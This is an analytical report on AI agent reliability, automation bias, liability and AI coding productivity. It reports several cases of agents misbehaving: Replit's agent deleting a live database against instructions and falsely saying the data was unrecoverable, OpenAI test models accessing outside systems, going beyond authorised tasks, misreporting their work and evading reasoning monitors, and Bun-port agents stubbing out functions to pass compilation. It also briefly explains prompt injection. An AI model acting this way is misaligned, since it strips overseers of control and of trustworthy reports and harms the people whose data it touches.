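Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on how many errors the checker finds. If the agent in the original example is right 90% of the time, a 20-minute check has to catch more than 37% of its errors, or the person would be better off doing the task alone. If the agent is right 95% of the time, the check has to catch more than 74% of its errors to be better than no check. Checkers therefore need to be more thorough as agents improve, even though the checkers will find errors less often and may stop expecting them.

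Automation bias is psychologists' term for excessive reliance on automated systems. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes its two forms, in which people either follow wrong advice or miss a problem because the system didn't point it out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI.

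Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an especially low detection rate among people reviewing Claude Code's approval prompts. In the study, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding project, and the researchers replaced the text of one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

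The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. Anthropic also used the results to justify a new product setting that replaces most of the prompts with an automatic classifier. The company reports that the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, a drop from 17% to 5% within a session is what one would expect if reviewers got tired or bored, and better motivation might not prevent it.

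Ordinary users approve 97% of these prompts, but that doesn't prove they are careless, since most commands are harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work. Reading a plan takes little time and can prevent hours of wasted work, so people may be focusing on the checks that seem most worthwhile. But a quarter of interactive sessions now start with the permission checks switched off, which suggests that users are also tired of being asked.

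According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easier than working it out alone, but otherwise they can make people trust the AI more. Having people decide before they see the AI's answer also helps. This could work for a doctor who needs a minute to read a scan, but for a 60-minute task it would use up all the time the agent was meant to save. Giving reviewers more time may not be enough either. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which examines automation bias in pathology, notes that time pressure increased reliance on automation in some studies and decreased it in others.

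### What surveys of trust measure

Unreliability was also the most common worry among the 80,508 Claude users whom an AI interviewer questioned for Anthropic in December 2025. It was raised by 26.7% of them, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3%, and participants named 2.3 concerns on average. The interviewer asked whether AI could develop in ways that went against their hopes or values, so the 26.7% figure doesn't measure how many people distrust agents. Half of the participants mentioned that AI saves time, while just under a fifth worried about losing time, for instance to checking. Because the interviews covered only Claude users, they would miss people who had given up on AI because of its mistakes.

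*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that companies' confidence in agents fell suddenly. In July 2026, 75% of respondents at companies with autonomous agents said they let agents make some changes to live systems without human review, or were working towards this within a year. In August, 56% said so. Over the same month, the share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

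These figures come from the technology news site VentureBeat, which surveyed different groups of its own readers and panel members each month. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at companies with autonomous agents, so chance alone could move the 56% by about 9 points either way. Only 32% already allowed such changes, and the rest of the 56% planned to. Plumb argues that the shift was real because it also appeared among people with the final say on AI purchases. But the share of respondents using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies are unlikely to have changed their tools that quickly, so the two surveys probably reached different kinds of companies.

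Forrester Consulting surveyed 409 senior IT decision-makers for the software company Boomi. According to Express Computer, only 34% trusted their agents' actions, although 86% of their organisations had moved beyond pilot projects. Forrester concluded that companies build trust by connecting agents properly to their data and other software, which Boomi sells products to do. According to TechRadar's *Companies confess their agentic AI goals aren't really working out*, the software company Camunda also found that a lack of trust was holding agents back, and it recommended "agentic orchestration", which it sells.

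A sponsor can choose the questions, the respondents and the results to publicise, though its commercial interest doesn't make the answers false. Most of these surveys also ask managers what they believe about their organisations rather than measuring what happens there, and small differences in wording matter. Several other surveys asked companies about letting AI act alone. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) covers one by the research firm Vanson Bourne, ITPro's *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations* covers one from the monitoring-software company Riverbed, and *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) covers the consultancy EY's own survey.

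| Survey | Respondents | Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help Net Security | 3,600 decision-makers at large companies | Our team's AI can act without routine review or human approval | 54% to 59%, depending on the type of AI |
| EY | 1,754 leaders at organisations that use agents | We let agents make or approve important business decisions | 41% |
| Plumb | About 118 people at companies with agents | We already let agents make some changes to live systems without review | 32% |
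| ITPro | IT managers and technology leaders | We don't want AI to make operational decisions without human approval | 77% |

The highest figures include older systems such as automated data entry, which have run without much supervision for years. A company could agree with all four statements if it let software process invoices, let an agent approve small purchases and update a website, but kept people in charge of its network.

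There may also be no contradiction between trust and behaviour. In EY's survey, 41% of organisations gave agents authority over important decisions and 55% named reliability or judgement among their top three obstacles, but these could be almost entirely different organisations. Similarly, in EY's consumer survey of more than 18,000 people, *Autonomous AI is no longer theoretical as adoption grows* (2026), the 16% who had used AI that acts without human intervention could be almost entirely different people from the 66% who called human oversight essential.

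By Boomi's figures, 86% of organisations are past the pilot stage but only 34% of respondents trust their agents, so at least 52% are using agents more widely without saying they trust them. That can be sensible. In the original example, using the agent and checking its work is the cheapest option at any success rate between 33% and 96.3%. Distrust is a problem only if people skip the checks, and 45% of the decision-makers in Vanson Bourne's survey believed their own people used AI output without checking its accuracy or suitability.

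## Rare severe failures, liability and permission to act

The calculations for checking an agent's work gave every uncaught error the same cost, but real errors vary widely in severity. A refund agent might word an apology badly or delete the order database, and a benchmark would count either as one failed task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) told the US standards agency that accuracy can't distinguish a mostly safe agent from one whose rare failures do irreversible harm (*Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*).

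A company deciding whether to let an agent act alone needs to know the expected loss, added up over every kind of failure:

expected loss = Σ (probability × severity)

Suppose a retailer's agent saves $3 per refund request, but one request in 20,000 causes $100,000 in damage. That damage costs an average of $5 per request, so the agent loses a net $2 per request on average. A pilot of 1,000 requests probably wouldn't reveal this, because there is a 95% chance that no such failure occurs and the agent appears to have saved $3,000.

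### How many clean trials are enough

If an agent fails at a rate *q*, and its failures are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without one is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*qn*)

This chance falls to 5% when *qn* is about 3. Statisticians therefore use the rule of three: after *n* trials without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 1,000 requests a day |
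|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 7 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 8 years |

Showing that an agent fails no more than once in 10,000 runs takes 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if there is one failure. Benchmarks are much too small for this. Even if an agent had succeeded in all 130 of its airline runs in the Princeton study, its true failure rate could still be 2.3%.

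The rule also assumes that someone would notice a failure. If the people reviewing 30,000 results miss most of the errors, as the testers of Claude Code's approval prompts did, some of the trials recorded as clean contained failures.

The evidence also applies only to the version that the company tested, and Rabanser and colleagues warn that each update can change an agent's reliability in ways that accuracy doesn't reveal. OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later. A retailer with 1,000 requests a day could have collected 75,000 trials in that time, enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 25,000. If it then switched to the new model, it would, strictly speaking, have to start again.

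That is too pessimistic in practice, because successive models have a lot in common, so a good record for one is some evidence about the next. A developer can also test on a larger scale than any one customer. Before release, OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 18,000 if there had been no failures. Astra did have some, but it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the earlier Sol model.

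Neither kind of testing helps much against deliberate attacks. Somebody can plant text in an email, invoice or web page to change what an agent does when it reads it, which security researchers call prompt injection. The model receives its user's instructions and the document as one stream of text, and developers have no dependable way to make it treat the document only as information. An agent might handle 30,000 ordinary invoices correctly and still follow instructions planted in a hostile one. Attackers choose their invoices deliberately and can reuse any that work.

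### What followed some real failures

The best-known ruling on liability for a chatbot's errors involved Air Canada. In 2022, the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to give him the discount. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said, and ordered it to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

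Rabanser and colleagues write that the case "established" organisations' legal responsibility for what their agents produce. "Established" is a little strong, because a small-claims tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. Still, the tribunal applied ordinary law on careless misstatements, and other courts could easily reason the same way.

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying the product out, even though he had told it not to change anything. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent wrongly reported that the data couldn't be recovered, but Lemkin got it back. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate customers' test databases from their live ones.

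OpenAI's models have also caused trouble on other organisations' systems. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, mentions an experimental model that accessed an Australian health-system database. In some ways this is harder to put right than a deletion, because a company can restore deleted records from a backup but can't undo an outsider's access to private ones.

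Also in July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing took part in a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks to improve isolation, network controls and monitoring.

The most expensive response so far to a failure found before release may have been OpenAI's decision, announced in late September, not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests, the model had gone beyond the tasks it was authorised to do without checking back, and hadn't always disclosed accurately what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports that Astra had also become better at completing complex tasks. OpenAI gave up that gain in capability because the model was worse at staying within limits, which is direct evidence that problems with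 permission to act can keep a more capable model out of real-world use.

But the delay was short. OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol almost immediately. It failed 4.3% of the time in a stress test of computer-use safety, compared with 17.4% for its predecessor. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI had by then resumed training its most capable models, after cutting off their internet access.

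OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists stronger safeguards, including expanded monitoring for misaligned behaviour and tighter access to the more permissive settings. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, a weakness closely related to one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI seems to have judged that it could manage these problems with outside controls, without first removing them from the model.

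### Who pays

The company that deploys an agent is usually the first to face a claim, because the customer dealt with that company and may never have heard of the model's developer. It can try to recover the money from its software supplier, but software contracts commonly cap what the supplier owes, often at about a year's fees. Under such a cap, a retailer that pays $50,000 a year for an agent would bear nearly all of a $2 million loss.

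New laws only partly change this. The European Union's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and make manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. But they compensate individuals for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost personal data, so a business that loses its own database still has to rely on its contract.

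Insurance could let a company pay a regular premium instead of bearing a rare, large loss itself, but the insurer also has to estimate how rare that loss is. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Insurers are cautious partly because thousands of companies may run agents on the same model. A faulty update to that model could cause claims from every customer on the same day, whereas house fires in different cities are nearly independent events.

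Specialist policies have begun to fill the gap. In 2025 the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched one that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. It might pay out if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, but probably not if a chatbot that had always been wrong 5% of the time made a very expensive mistake. Such policies therefore give companies a financial reason to measure an agent's reliability before deploying it, but they don't necessarily cover the rare failures that worry managers most.

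In some fields, the law requires human judgement whatever the agent's record:

- **Medicine.** Since 2025, California has required a doctor or other qualified health professional to make the decision when a health insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary.
- **Finance and public services.** EU data-protection law restricts purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan or a benefit. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

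Under these rules, a person must spend time checking the agent's work, which limits the gain from even a perfect agent. Lawmakers can relax such duties, as Britain did in a 2025 act for many automated decisions. A company may also meet the duty with a reviewer who approves nearly everything, which would save time but provide little protection.

### Self-driving cars as a precedent

Self-driving cars are the best-documented example of companies earning permission to leave an AI system unattended in public. In 2005, five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course in a race run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and in October 2020, 15 years after the race, it opened a service without safety drivers to the general public in Phoenix.

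Narayanan uses self-driving as an example of how the speed of adoption limits the speed of innovation, since the technology has to improve through use. Developers need many miles on real roads to find unusual situations, but they can't safely let the car drive that far unsupervised until it handles those situations well. They spent much of the 15 years working around this problem with safety drivers, simulation and small service areas.

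The rule of three explains why the safety evidence also took so long. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its cars do better. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. For most of its history, Waymo had driven too few miles to show this, even if there had been no deaths.

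Waymo instead compares itself with human drivers on more frequent events. It reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% lower than the 3.77 for people driving in the same areas. Over 271.3 million miles, its cars had about 182 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,023, a difference far too large to be due to chance. They also had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. At intersections, they had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 expected for human drivers.

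These are the company's own figures, and it has updated its software many times over those miles. But Waymo adds about 50 million miles each quarter, so it can check a recent version fairly quickly for changes in the common kinds of crash. A firm that wanted similar evidence for an office agent would need a less serious error that occurs often and tends to accompany severe failures. Attempts to exceed a refund limit might qualify.

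Waymo's robotaxi service has grown quickly since it became dependable. It went from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in early 2026 and now operates in 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that the cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September. Nearly half of the miles carried no passenger, so the service is still inefficient even though it has permission to drive.

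Waymo also lost part of its permission to operate despite a good average record. On 5 November 2026, three of its driverless cars entered a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get around highway-patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. California's motor vehicle department then barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. СЕГА's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) reports that the department called the cars an immediate threat to public safety because they had repeatedly entered active work zones, with similar incidents in May. Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market where it offered them but kept operating on city streets.

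An overall crash rate is a poor measure of how cars handle an unusual situation, as the ban shows. Construction zones make up a small part of all driving, so cars could handle them badly without much effect on the average. Because freeway driving was easy to separate from the rest of the service, the regulator could restrict it without treating the whole service as untrustworthy.

### How far the comparison holds for office software

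Most office work should require less evidence of reliability than driving, because a collision can't be undone, while putting a meeting in the wrong calendar does almost no harm. Companies can also distribute software to a million users without building vehicles or asking a regulator for permission in each state. Waymo's history therefore doesn't show that an agent for drafting reports needs 15 years of testing.

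In other respects, though, office agents have the harder problem. Driving is one job, and police and insurance records show how often people crash. Few companies know how often their employees send a confidential file to the wrong person, so they can't tell whether an agent is better or worse. Human mistakes can be just as severe. In 2017, an engineer at the software company GitLab accidentally deleted its live database, and the company permanently lost about six hours of data. A company would struggle to prove that an agent makes such mistakes less often than people do, even if the agent were an improvement.

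Responsibility is also clearer for self-driving cars than for office agents. *What Automated Driving Can Teach Us About Generative AI* (2023), by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, suggests applying the principle that "companies drive vehicles" to automated driving. Waymo develops the driving system and runs the service, so it has both the information and the incentive to prevent crashes. With an office agent, one company may train the model, a second build the product and a third connect it to customer records. Each can blame the others after a failure, and none sees all the evidence beforehand.

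### Limiting the damage instead of proving it is rare

Companies can also limit how much a failure can cost. If the retailer's agent can't access the database or refund more than $200 per request, the failure that happens once in 20,000 requests costs at most $200. The expected loss falls from $5 per request to one cent, and the retailer no longer needs 60,000 clean trials before it can safely start. It would also want a daily limit on total refunds, since an agent could repeat the same wrong refund thousands of times.

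Companies can set such limits by running an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that can't reach live systems. They can also let an agent read records but not change them, delay payments so that someone can cancel them, and keep backups that the agent can't delete. Replit's separation of test and live databases is another example. Restricting access also limits the damage from hidden instructions, because an agent that reads strangers' emails can't leak customer records if it has no access to them.

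Such limits are stronger than instructions. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI advises developers to tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, but to check in before irreversible or destructive actions. This is sensible, but it depends on the model following the instruction and recognising which actions are irreversible. In Lemkin's case with Replit, a written instruction was the only barrier, and it failed.

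Most actions seem suited to this approach. In Anthropic's usage data, only 0.8% of agents' actions were classed as irreversible, so a person could approve those and let the agent take the rest without approval. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would need about eight approvals. The reviewer would also be more likely to stay alert than someone who has to approve hundreds of harmless commands.

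Some losses are hard to limit this way. A company can't take back bad medical advice once a patient has acted on it, and an agent that must read confidential files to do its job can disclose them if it can send messages. Isolation can also fail, as the Hugging Face breach showed. Tight limits make an agent less valuable too, because if it can't change live systems, someone else has to.

Companies have nonetheless kept deploying agents. Investors valued Replit at $3 billion about two months after its agent deleted Lemkin's database. OpenAI started rolling out GPT-6 Astra less than two months after the Hugging Face breach. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* says some cybersecurity customers got access first, with other paying customers to follow. OpenAI added monitoring to every external use in which the model operates tools, which it says takes significant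 computing power. In these cases, fear of rare failures changed how companies released and used agents much more than it reduced their willingness to use them.

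## Software development as a test case

Programmers took up AI earlier than most workers, and researchers can follow the results more closely than in other trades. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, came out in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. Coding agents later went from research papers to working products in about a year, as Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Much?*. Code is also quick to test, because a computer can rerun thousands of tests in minutes once someone has written them.

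Software work also leaves detailed digital records. Each saved set of changes, called a commit, has an author and a date. On a shared project, the developer then opens a pull request, which asks colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the main version. Sites such as GitHub log commits, pull requests and releases, which are numbered versions that users can install. Researchers can therefore compare a developer's output before and after the developer adopts an agent, which would be much harder to do for a lawyer or an architect.

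### METR's trials with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of AI coding tools that METR ran between February and June 2025. The 16 developers had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Because they defined the tasks beforehand, they couldn't make AI look productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces.

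Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed AI had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%. Surveys that ask programmers how much time AI saves them may therefore be unreliable.

The trial is now mainly of historical interest. The developers mostly used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. They knew their projects very well, and those projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards. Becker and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which AI sped programmers up by 21% and 56%, but on artificial exercises. The 56% figure was for writing a very basic web server, a program models have probably seen many times in training.

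METR (2026) published results from a second trial in February, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer intervals include zero, so these results don't prove that AI saved time. METR still thinks it probably did, and by more than the estimates suggest, because many developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld some tasks from the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

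Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If all the tasks take equally long by hand, the true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds from a study half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving falls to 17%. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they weren't allowed to use AI. If those were the slowest tasks, working by hand would look faster than it was.

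This reasoning assumes that developers know which tasks AI helps with, but the first trial showed that they can be wrong about whether it helps at all. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably deterred some people for reasons unrelated to AI. The estimates are still more likely too low than too high, but this trial doesn't show by how much.

METR has proposed several redesigns, each with a drawback. If researchers set the tasks, developers can't withhold any, but the work becomes less realistic. If researchers randomly assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none, even more developers may refuse to take part. METR is also considering shorter trials with higher pay, which might persuade developers to work without AI for a few days. Hours per task may also be the wrong measure for developers who run several agents at once and do other work while the agents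 run.

### Amdahl's law

Writing code is only part of a developer's job. Developers also work out what users need, agree on a design, review colleagues' changes and prepare releases. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall effect of speeding up one part of a process:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Here *f* is the part's share of the original time, and *s* is how many times faster the part becomes. If coding takes 12 hours of a 40-hour week and becomes ten times faster, it takes 1.2 hours. The other 28 hours don't change, so the same work takes 29.2 hours, and the developer is 1.37 times faster overall.

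| Coding's share of the work | Coding 2× faster | Coding 10× faster | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18× | 1.37× | 1.43× |
| 50% | 1.33× | 1.82× | 2× |
| 90% | 1.82× | 5.26× | 10× |

If a developer spends 30% of a 40-hour week coding, a tenfold speed-up in coding saves 10.8 hours, and instant coding would save only 1.2 hours more. The developer loses the 10.8-hour saving if writing instructions, waiting for agents and checking their code take that much extra time.

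The law assumes that the rest of the work stays the same, but it may not. Agents can help with testing and review, a company can drop a step, and people may take on projects they would never have attempted by hand.

### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company told its developers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

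Because the developers started using AI at different times, the researchers could compare each developer's output before and after starting, then subtract the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. But the developers chose when to start and how heavily to use AI, and those choices may have coincided with other changes in how they worked.

By April 2026, active developers were opening an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Of this 2.09-fold increase, the researchers' preferred estimate attributes a 1.46-fold increase to AI. The rest was part of a company-wide rise that may have had other causes. The estimate for AI is also uncertain, because developers who get more done also accumulate more AI use.

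The extra pull requests seem to contain real work. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and the number of new features rose faster than the number of pull requests overall. But bug fixes rose faster still, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code.

Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by 44% in projects created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which developers working on mature projects were slower with AI.

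By Amdahl's law, doubling output requires AI to speed up at least half of the work, unless the company cuts back on something else. This company cut back on human review. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Since the total had also tripled, the number that no human reviewed must have risen roughly ninefold.

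Much of the remaining human review was also cursory. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while about half still got an approval without comment. The share covered by AI reviewers rose from 19% to 84%.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures could miss problems that build up slowly, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about half of the test-passing patches, often for faults of that kind.

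The researchers treat the company as an upper bound because it did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. By the end, AI had written about 90% of pull requests, yet output per developer had only about doubled. AI laboratories' claims about how much of their code AI writes should therefore not be read as claims about speed. *Who Is Using AI to Code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) gives an even starker example from public code, estimating that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States and that this has raised output by 3.6%.

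### Is review a bottleneck elsewhere?

Reviewers outside this company also report more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 of them and found that 78% have had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, though only 58% called the increase moderate or significant.

The evidence on delays is mixed. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's on average. Agents' pull requests may have merged faster because developers give agents simpler tasks. He and colleagues' comparison partly corrects for this.

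Some changes also merge quickly because nobody else looks at them. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged open-source pull requests written by a person with AI help had no review or comment from anyone else.

AI may not be the only reason for the lack of review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Humans reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of it. The gap disappeared when the study weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific developers account for most of it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents, the review rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could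 detect any AI use.

### From written code to used software

A merged pull request still has to reach users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through each stage of getting code to users. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, because many apparent non-adopters in the same year might have been using AI privately.

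The table shows how much output had changed 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. "Supervised agents" work alongside a developer, while "independent agents" finish a task on their own and then hand it over.

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Independent agents | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3× |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8× |
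| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5× |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3× |

In the study, AI raised commits by 180% but releases by only 30%. The pattern is convincing, but the comparison exaggerates it somewhat. The 180% includes independent agents while the 30% doesn't, and without those agents the increase in commits is 145%. Both figures are also sums of separate estimates, and no developer in the study went through all three steps, because the autocomplete users adopted it in 2022 and the agent users adopted agents in 2025.

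The estimates are also averages of each developer's percentage change, so a person who goes from one commit a week to three counts as much as one who goes from 20 to 60. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers but by 62% among the most active. Total output therefore grew less than the averages suggest.

The estimate for releases is the least certain. It covers only developers who had published a release shortly before adopting the tool, and some projects take longer than 30 weeks to produce another. The effect was 29% for Claude Code users but close to zero for users of GitHub's supervised agent and OpenAI's Codex. Release counts also exclude any extra features developers put into each release.

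Developers might also adopt a new tool just as they get busy, which would make any tool look effective. To check this, the researchers ran the same analysis on Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Commits rose by 23% after developers adopted it. Even if timing caused all of that increase, most of agents' effect on commits would remain.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25, which means that more code is a poor replacement for the effort of reviewing and releasing it. If the supply of code became unlimited, a stage's output would rise at most by a factor of

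(1 − *θ*)^(σ/(σ − 1))

where *θ* is the percentage by which the stage's output normally rises when the supply of code rises by 1%. With *θ* at 0.5, the limit is 1.26. Amdahl's law would allow a doubling if coding took half of the time. The model's limit is lower because it assumes that developers don't move the time they save on coding into later stages. In practice they can, so the real limit is probably higher.

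The researchers also looked for an effect on users in data from the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a software download site. The number of new apps has increased since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's and Chrome's stores but hardly at all on SourceForge. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, hasn't increased in any of the four. A growing share of new apps fails to reach even a modest audience.

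The new apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet, and the data are consistent with both. Downloads are also a poor measure for much useful software. A company that builds a tool for its own 50 accountants benefits without publishing anything, so the tool wouldn't appear in GitHub's public records or app stores.

### Bun's eleven-day rewrite

The strongest evidence against the idea that most of the benchmark gains are lost in real-world use comes from Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that were causing crashes. Sumner reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that agents translated all 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days in May. He estimates that the job would have taken three engineers about a year.

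Sumner ran up to 64 copies of an early version of Claude Fable 5 at once. He first spent about three hours working out rules with Claude for translating Zig patterns into Rust, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one copy wrote the Rust version, two others looked for mistakes without seeing the first copy's reasoning, and another applied the corrections. The agents then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and a long list of failing tests until all the tests passed. At list prices, the work would have cost about $165,000.

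Three features made this project unusually suitable for agents:

- The existing program already defined what nearly every part of the new one should do, so nobody had to decide what users wanted.
- Bun's tests were in TypeScript and checked its behaviour from outside. They worked equally well on the Zig and Rust versions, and made more than a million individual checks.
- The agents could translate many files at the same time, with little need to redesign anything.

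Even so, the project needed an expert. Some agents got their code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders, and others disrupted one another's work in the shared code. Sumner watched for such problems and changed the agents' instructions. The tests also missed at least 19 new bugs, which the team later fixed. In one case, a temporary value that an agent had left in the code sharply reduced the number of file names Bun could handle.

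Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and the estimate of three engineers for a year is his own. But there is some outside evidence that the new version works in practice. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun.

The rewrite also took longer to reach users than to write. Sumner merged it on 14 May, and Claude Code began using it on 17 June. On 19 July, Willison noted that Bun itself had still released it only in its early-access version. If a hand-written port would have taken a year, plus the same 34 days to reach Claude Code, AI cut the total from about 399 days to 45, a ninefold speed-up compared with 33-fold for the writing alone. That would still be far larger than the increases in pull requests and releases that the other studies found.

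However, calling this a speed-up may be wrong. Sumner says his team would never have stopped other work for a year to do the port by hand, so without AI it wouldn't have happened. Studies that compare the same tasks with and without AI miss this kind of benefit.

### Are the losses shrinking?

The gain that reaches users seems to be growing, but so far it is a shrinking share of the gain in coding output. In Demirer and colleagues' data, autocomplete raised releases by 10% and supervised agents raised them by 20%. But the increase in releases was 28% as large as the increase in commits for autocomplete, and only 19% as large for supervised agents. Amdahl's law predicts this pattern, because the faster coding gets, the more the remaining steps limit the overall gain.

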